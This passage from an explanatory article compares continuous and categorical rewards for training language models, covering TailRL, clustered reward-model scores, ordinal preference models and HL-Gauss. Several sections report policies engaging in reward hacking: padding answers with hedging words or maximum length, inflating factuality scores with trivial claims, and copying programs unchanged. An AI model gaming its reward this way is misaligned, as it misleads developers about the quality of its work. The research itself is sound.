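The reference policy gives each of the four responses 25%. A policy that answers with C 99.9% of the time and D 0.1% has a higher average score, 0.70 against 0.61. But its TailRL value is lower, −1.73 against −0.53, because it rarely answers with D, which scores 0.95, and no other response scores above 0.7. A policy that never answered with D would have a value of minus infinity.

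As in MaxRL, the estimate comes from dividing credit among the responses that succeed, now at each threshold separately. The weight of response $i$ is

$$\omega_i=\int_0^{r_i}\frac{d\tau}{\text{number of responses in the group with scores above }\tau}.$$

For the example, the calculation goes up the scale in four steps:

1. All four responses exceed every threshold below 0.2, so each gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. This is A's total.
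2. B, C and D share the stretch from 0.2 to 0.6 and get 0.4/3 = 0.133 each, which brings B to 0.183.
3. C and D share the stretch from 0.6 to 0.7 and get 0.05 each, which brings C to 0.233.
4. D alone gets the stretch from 0.7 to 0.95, which brings it to 0.483.

The weights add up to 0.95, the highest score in the group. Subtracting their average, 0.2375, gives advantages of −0.188, −0.054, −0.004 and 0.246. RLOO and GRPO push C up because its score is above average, but TailRL leaves C almost unchanged and pushes up D instead.

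TailRL removes the choice of a threshold, but its weights still depend on how the developer's chosen scale spaces the scores. If C had scored 0.94, its weight would be 0.353 and D's 0.363, and both would go up by similar amounts. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the weights by the same constant, so their proportions stay the same. Stretching one part of the scale more than another does change the proportions, and Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving some thresholds more weight than others.

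TailRL's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the expected best-of-$k$ score for every $k$, each weighted by $1/k$. With groups of $N$ responses, the method optimises the first $N$ terms of this sum, or the first $N-1$ if it subtracts the average weight.

### Mazes, clicks and faster programs

In the earlier experiment with boxes around objects, TailRL did better with 16 samples per image than GRPO and RLOO did with 1,024. Three further experiments test when such an advantage appears. In all of them, every method trained on the same graded reward, so the differences in their results come from how they used the reward.

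In the maze experiment, a transformer with 3 million parameters received a 17-by-17 maze as text and generated a path. Half of the reward depended on how close the path ended to the goal, and the other half on reaching the goal by a short route, so only a shortest path earned 1. The experiment varied how rare success was at the start, using models that initially found a shortest path between 0.012% and 0.83% of the time. TailRL, GRPO and RLOO all learned well from the better starting models, but only TailRL learned reliably from the worst ones.

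The partial credit was evidently not enough to lead GRPO and RLOO to the goal. Their outputs lost variety within a few hundred steps, and their paths stayed about as short as at the start. But TailRL also needs some successes to amplify. Starting from a success rate of 0.024%, it barely learned with four samples per maze and learned well with 16. With 256 mazes in each step, four samples per maze produce about one shortest path every four steps, while 16 produce about one per step. GRPO and RLOO did not improve comparably with up to 256 samples per maze.

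In the interface experiment, vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to click on the right part of a screenshot. The reward gave 1 point for a click inside the target, up to 1 for closeness to its centre and 0.5 for a readable answer. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with a single attempt on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test based on professional software, but TailRL did better with more attempts. Its 3-billion-parameter model found the target within eight attempts as often as RLOO's did within 1,024, and the larger model needed four.

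These ratios are impressive partly because RLOO's curve is so flat. A model that repeats the same click gains little from a thousand tries. The ratios also matter only if something can recognise the right click among several. If the computer carries out the first click, the two methods perform about equally. Each method had only one training run at each size, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

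In the code-speed experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow C++ programs. An incorrect program received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed relative to the original, so copying the input unchanged reliably gave a reward of 1. At the start of training, 74.4% of the outputs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

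| Method | Average reward in training | Best of 1,024 attempts on test programs |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | just below 1 | 0.96 times the original speed |
| GRPO | just below 1 | 0.98 times |
| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 times |

Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, so more than 98% of their programs were correct but practically none was faster. Models trained with TailRL wrote programs that were correct less often but much faster on average.

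GRPO and RLOO are supposed to maximise average reward, but their averages in the second column are lower than TailRL's. They fell short because training converged early on a safe answer, not because they had the wrong objective. The model then stopped producing the faster programs that would have earned higher rewards.

For example, suppose that in a group of 16 programs, 12 are wrong, three are copies of the original and one is three times as fast as the original. RLOO gives the fast program an advantage of 2.8 and each copy 0.67, or about 4 to 1. TailRL gives them 2.06 and 0.06, or 33 to 1. If every program had the starting chances above, about 71% of groups would contain no faster version, and in those groups both methods would favour copying. Only the other 29% or so could favour a faster program, so their updates need to favour it strongly. All three methods trained for one pass through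 the data, with three runs each, and TailRL was still improving at the end.

As with the boxes, a program computed the reward in all three experiments, so an unusually high score nearly always meant an unusually good response. With a reward model or a judge, the highest score in a group may belong to the response that is most overrated. TailRL would give that response the whole top stretch of the scale. Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not test it on such scores.

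## When do categories train better than raw scores?

A reward model's scores differ partly because of errors, unlike an exact measurement such as box overlap. Training can push a policy towards those errors, so a developer may gain more than they lose by discarding small differences in score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Discretizing Reward Models*.

### Equal answers with unequal scores

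One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers name players who won an event there, and the other two are wrong, so an ideal reward model would need only two scores. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, but −15.4 and −19.3 to Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, but they scored −1.7 and −8.2.

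Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. It can directly harm training. The eight scores average above −13, so GRPO would give the correct answers Cabal and Farah negative advantages and make them less likely.

To measure the problem, let $u(y)$ be the true quality of a response, which comes in whole-number levels, and let ε be a tolerance below which a score gap counts as a tie. Two rates then describe a reward model:

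$$D(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon\;\big|\;u(a)>u(b)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon\;\big|\;u(a)=u(b)\big].$$

Discriminative ability is how often the better response scores clearly higher, and specificity is how often two equally good responses count as tied. On the Wimbledon prompt, with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%. Benchmarks for reward models mostly test discriminative ability, and the best models agree with human preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench.

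### A perfect ranking can still mislead

Suppose the score is $r=s\,u+d+\eta$, where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring levels of quality, $d$ is a constant, and the error $\eta$ always lies between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Two errors always differ by less than $s$, so the better response always scores higher, but two equally good responses almost never get the same score. Treating score gaps smaller than ε as ties labels more of these equal pairs correctly but misses some real differences. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and ε is in units of $s$, then $D=1-\varepsilon^2/2$ for neighbouring levels and $\mathrm{Spec}=\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$.

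| Rule | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, tolerance 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw score, tolerance 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| Raw score, tolerance 2/3 (the best) | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Two categories, threshold midway between the levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison favours discretising because it assumes that quality has only two levels and that the developer knows the midpoint between them. If quality varies continuously, no two responses are exactly equal and specificity has no meaning. The result for normally distributed errors is more realistic. If their standard deviation is half the distance between levels, then at a tolerance of 0.1 the midpoint threshold lowers discriminative ability from 90% to 71% and raises specificity from 11% to 73%. The average of the two rates improves for any size of error, but Viswanathan and colleagues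 prove that the improvement approaches zero as the reward model approaches perfection. That average also weights the two rates equally, and a developer who cares more about detecting real differences than about avoiding false ones might not accept the loss of discriminative ability.

Here $\eta$ is a fixed property of the response, such as its tone or length, so it favours the same kind of text every time and the policy can learn to produce more of it. Small random errors would matter little, because they would mostly cancel over many updates. GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good responses with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as they would with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If all four shared a category, their advantages would be zero, which is correct for equally good responses.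 When the responses really differ, a group with no signal wastes computation.

### Clustering the scores

Since nobody knows the true levels, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each prompt from the scores themselves, without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each response, then score it four more times with a random 2% of the network's units switched off. This is Monte Carlo dropout, and the spread of the repeated scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
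2. Treat each score as normally distributed with that spread, and calculate for every pair the probability that the two scores lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Group the responses so that every pair within a cluster exceeds a minimum probability, such as 80%.
4. Replace the scores with whole numbers in order of the clusters' averages.

In the four-response example, B and C are 0.1 apart. With Δ = 0.15 and little uncertainty, they would form one cluster, and the rewards for A, B, C and D would be 1, 2, 2 and 3. GRPO's advantages would change from −1.53, −0.05, 0.32 and 1.25 to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update would still strongly favour D but would no longer favour C over B.

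Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts have several correct answers. They treated all the correct answers as equally good and all the wrong ones as equally bad. Each cell of the table gives discriminative ability, specificity and their average, as percentages.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Cut at the median | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2, 42.4, **70.8** | 67.6, 60.4, **64.0** | 97.4, 52.5, **74.9** |
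| Skywork V2 | 98.1, 45.2, **71.7** | 67.3, 60.1, **63.7** | 96.0, 50.4, **73.2** |
| GRM | 97.0, 41.4, **69.2** | 66.5, 59.4, **62.9** | 82.6, 78.5, **80.6** |
| ArmoRM | 93.3, 35.4, **64.4** | 65.7, 58.7, **62.2** | 85.4, 56.0, **70.7** |

Splitting the scores at the median did worse than using the raw scores, because it puts half the responses on each side regardless of how many are correct. The Wimbledon prompt had six correct answers and two wrong ones, so even a perfect ranking would put two correct answers in the lower half with both wrong ones. Of the 12 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, four would then be tied. That is a third of the pairs, which is close to the loss in the table.

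The advantage of clusters is less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate test of how many dropout samples to use, the default setting for Skywork V1 averaged 70.9 instead of 74.9, which would leave almost no gain over raw scores. Clustering also lowered Skywork V1's accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% on RewardBench 2's own measure, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one.

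It is also unclear how much the dropout contributes. Two responses can merge only if their scores are less than Δ apart, and greater uncertainty then makes merging *less* likely. For example, Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 apart, and the Skywork setting is Δ = 10. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability that they belong together is 86%, which is enough to merge them. If the standard deviation is 3, the probability falls to 77%, and they stay separate. One would expect a developer to pool uncertain scores more readily. Most of the pooling therefore comes from Δ, which Viswanathan and colleagues set for each reward model with the help of 13 handwritten prompts. A rule that merged any scores less than Δ apart might do as well, but they did not include one in their comparison.

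Clustering also cannot repair a ranking error. At the same setting and with little uncertainty, it would put Cabal and Farah in the same cluster as the two wrong answers.

### Training on clusters

In the next experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built a known flaw into the reward. They made two mixtures of preference pairs. In 80% of the pairs in one mixture and 90% in the other, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both responses were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". They fitted a reward model to each mixture and trained policies on its scores.

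Policies trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, the policy answered a riddle with "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" at step 32, and by step 112 nearly every sentence of its answer contained "possibly". Clustered scores allowed a little more hedging but kept the gain in instruction-following, and the answer to the riddle stopped changing at step 64. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%, so limiting the range of a reward does not replace removing false distinctions. The experiment suits clustering because the hedging preference appeared only between responses of equal correctness. Clustering would not remove a bias strong enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

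In the more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a mixture of tasks, using four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty. Measuring each policy on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons, each based on three runs. Clusters were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the differences in the other 14 were within one standard deviation. The table gives the results for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2% before training.

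| Reward model | β | Raw scores | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

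The 18-point drop for Skywork V2 misses statistical significance only because the clustered runs varied so much. The figures are consistent with two normal runs and one near zero, and Viswanathan and colleagues report that one run failed by answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. Some runs on raw scores failed the same way, so clustering may not have caused the failure, but "never significantly worse" is still a weaker finding than it sounds.

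Clustering helped most where training on raw scores left the model worse at mathematics than before, which happened with GRM at the weaker KL penalty and with ArmoRM at both penalties. In those cases, clustering reduced the loss but did not bring the model back to 47.2%. With GRM, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 recovered nine points on raw scores, compared with six from clustering, and at the higher β raw scores and clusters performed almost equally well. A stronger KL penalty adds no computation, while clustering made training take about 15% longer. All these results come from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO, which is likely to be the algorithm most affected by small false differences.

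### Other trials of coarser rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models to write with a chosen sentiment or without toxicity. They rewarded each token for how much it shifted a classifier's prediction. They worried that the policy would learn to exploit the classifier, so they divided the rewards into quantiles and added random noise to each reward while keeping it within its quantile. The noise scrambles the order of rewards within a quantile but preserves the order of the quantiles. Their complete method beat Quark, which also uses quantiles, but it differed in several other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the binning.

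In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward while training a companion chatbot for emotional conversation. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on preference pairs in which the chosen responses tended to be longer. It reached 98% accuracy on held-out pairs, but policies trained on its scores soon wrote maximum-length responses regardless of content. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving its answers.

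Scoring each response by the probability that it beat a fixed reference answer delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing that probability with a simple win or loss delayed it further, though Zhang and colleagues don't say by how much. A bias towards length remains under a win-or-loss reward, since a long response still beats the reference more easily, but lengthening a response that already wins doesn't raise its reward. Zhang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people compare responses more naturally than they estimate probabilities.

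The same report also contains contrary evidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own judge with a reward based only on its final verdict, the judge soon stopped improving on held-out data and its reasoning became fragile. It kept improving when they multiplied that reward by a graded score for the quality of its reasoning.

In a larger trial, reported in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to make fewer false statements. Their binary reward was 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The continuous alternative, VeriScore, extracts the claims from a response and checks them one at a time. With the smaller model, the binary reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for VeriScore. In the paper's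 headline comparison, the model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore.

A model can easily inflate its share of correct claims. A response with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.8, and adding ten safe, trivial facts raises it to 0.9 without correcting either mistake. Under the binary reward, the padded response still gets 0. A model can also exploit the binary reward, because a response that asserts almost nothing can't contradict anything. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to prevent this, and reported that the trained models made nearly as many correct claims as before. On short questions, the models learned to answer "I don't know" more often, as intended.

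The two rewards came from different checking procedures, so the experiment doesn't compare the same score before and after discretising. Checking a whole response at once may be more reliable than extracting and checking every claim. Whole-response checking was also two to four times faster.

### When one crash outweighs everything else

An exact score can still train a model badly. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler in which a language model does the buying for 90 days and the simulator calculates the profit. To train Qwen3.8-27B, they restored the simulation to a morning saved from another model's earlier run and had the policy finish the quarter from there four times.

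One version of the training used RLOO with profit in thousands of dollars. A run that broke off because of a malformed command or an overlong output counted as a loss of about $65,000. Suppose one of four runs crashes and the other three each lose $20,000. RLOO compares each run with the average of the other three, so every surviving run gets an advantage of

$$-20-\frac{-20-20-65}{3}=15.$$

Surviving runs in groups with a crash got an average advantage of 15.3, including some that earned over $3,000 less than the saved run. Real differences in skill were much smaller. In groups whose completed runs fell on both sides of the saved run's profit, those above it earned on average only $721 more than those below, or 0.7 in the same units as the advantage. The policy therefore learned mainly from which runs had avoided crashing, and training strongly reinforced any habit a surviving run happened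 to have, such as long-winded reasoning.

The other version used MaxRL and gave a reward of 1 to each run that finished with more profit than the saved run, and 0 to every other run. Within a group, all runs with a reward of 0 get the same advantage, whether they crashed or finished without beating the saved run's profit. Over the first four updates, which started from identical saved mornings, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards and to 94% with binary rewards.

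Bansal and colleagues point out that they compared whole training recipes, not just rewards, because the two versions also compute advantages differently. The trouble came from the size of the crash penalty. Scoring a crash just below the worst completed run would have removed most of that trouble while keeping the dollar differences. But with the binary reward, all four runs got the same label in 8 of the 16 groups, so those groups contributed nothing to training. On a business it had not seen, the policy trained with binary rewards lost $1,489 less than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,133, so it is uncertain whether training raised profit.

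### Are ratings numbers at all?

The steps on a rating scale may not be equal. A step from 1 to 2 might separate a useless answer from a poor one, while a step from 4 to 5 reflects taste. Averages and differences have a clear meaning only on a scale with equal steps, which statisticians call an interval scale, and people's ratings may be only ordinal. One attempt to get around this is to measure willingness to pay, since a dollar is worth the same anywhere on the scale.

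Averaging ratings can put responses in the wrong order when the gaps between grades are not equal. Suppose two raters both give response X a 3, while response Y gets a 2 and a 5. Y has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if the grades from 1 to 5 are worth 0, 1, 3, 3.6 and 4 to the raters, X is worth 3 and Y only 2.5. Least-squares losses such as REBEL's have the same weakness when their scores are ratings, because they give every one-point gap the same target. On the view that only the order of the grades is meaningful, a developer who reduces ratings to an order loses no real information.

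An ordinal model keeps the order of the grades and estimates the distances between them from the data. Statisticians have used such models since at least 1980, and Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply them to comparisons in which annotators say how strongly they prefer one response. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two responses' scores, and number the possible answers from "clearly worse" upwards. The model places cut points $c_1<c_2<\dots$ along the scale of gaps and sets

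$$\Pr(\text{answer}\le k)=\sigma(c_k-\Delta).$$

The probability of answer $k$ is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. Suppose there are four answers, with cut points at −2, 0 and 2, and the true gap is 1. The model predicts "clearly better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 46%, "slightly worse" 22% and "clearly worse" 5%. Training adjusts the cut points and the reward model together to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. If annotators rarely use "slightly better", the cut points around it move closer together. With a single cut point at zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

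Alternatively, the developer can assign each answer a number in advance, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) uses such numbers as soft labels. Using only 0 and 1 gives ordinary binary feedback. This approach is simpler, but it again assumes that the developer knows how far apart the answers are.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that earlier methods, which add a margin or a weight to the Bradley–Terry loss, do not model how people choose among several grades of preference. They report consistent improvements across benchmarks, and their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. This measure is lenient because it can count "slightly better" as correct when the annotator answered "slightly worse".

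Ordinal models learn a reward from categories but still output a continuous score. A policy trained on that score can exploit its errors, as it could with any other score, unless the developer uses the cut points to turn the score back into a category and rewards only that.

### Categories that keep the number

Categories can also help a network predict a number without discarding that number. A value function, for example, predicts how much reward will follow from a given point, and developers usually train it with squared error. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Jesse Farebrother and colleagues instead treated the prediction as a classification problem, using HL-Gauss, a loss that Ehsan Imani and Martha White proposed in 2018.

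HL-Gauss divides the range of values into bins and replaces the target number with a normal distribution centred on it. For example, with bins 0.1 wide, a target of 0.62 might become a normal distribution with mean 0.62 and standard deviation 0.075. Each bin's target probability is its share of that distribution.

| Bin | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
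| Target probability | 5% | 34% | 46% | 13% | 1% |

The network outputs a probability for each bin and is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Averaging the bin midpoints, weighted by these probabilities, turns the output back into a number. The same calculation on the target gives 0.62 again, whereas putting the whole target in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 would give 0.65. Averaging a judge's possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, recovers a finer score in the same way.

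Farebrother and colleagues found that the change improved agents on Atari games, robotic manipulation, chess and a language-model version of Wordle. They attribute most of the benefit to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. With squared error, a target ten times further from the prediction produces a gradient ten times as large, so a few bad targets can dominate an update. Cross-entropy limits this effect because the gradient on each bin's logit is bounded. The KL version of RPO is less sensitive to extreme score gaps than the squared version for a similar reason.

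So a developer who suspects that squared error is the problem can still keep the magnitudes. DRO's value network, which learns $\beta\log Z(x)$ by least squares, is a natural place to try a loss of this kind.

### What separates these results from those favouring raw scores

Whether categories train better than raw scores depends mostly on where the scores come from. Raw scores did best on the box, maze and program-speed tasks, where a program measured the result and the highest-scoring response was in fact the best. With a learned judge, searching for high scores also favors responses that the judge overrates. If 16 responses are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring response will be overrated by an average of 1.8 standard deviations of the error.

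The noisier the scores, the coarser the categories should be. In the four-response example, errors of 0.1 would often reverse the order of B and C, so merging those two loses little, but merging C with D, as a threshold of 0.65 does, hides a difference that is usually real. A handful of categories can keep most of a score's information, so a developer can remove many false distinctions without reducing the scores to two categories.

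The categories must also allow ties. Preference pairs are labels too, but they don't protect against oversensitivity, as the pairs of acceptable refusals showed. So the evidence for clusters doesn't support turning scores into pairs.

Errors in raw scores do little harm unless training optimises the policy heavily for those scores. In the hedging experiment, raw scores worked well at first, and the chatbot's responses lengthened only after thousands of samples. With GRM, a stronger KL penalty closed most of the gap between raw scores and clusters. Developers therefore gain less from discretising if they train briefly or keep the policy near its starting point.

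Verma generally prefers continuous rewards and recommends binary ones only for tasks that are truly pass-or-fail and that the model already passes sometimes. On this account, the safest continuous reward is one that measures the goal itself, as box overlap does. Where no such measure exists, a reliable category can limit how much less reliable scores count. In Verma's search agent, adding graded rewards for citing evidence and keeping costs down improved both, but the share of exactly correct answers fell. To stop the agent from earning these rewards with wrong answers, Verma multiplied them by a factor that was zero for a completely wrong answer and grew as the answer overlapped more with the correct one.
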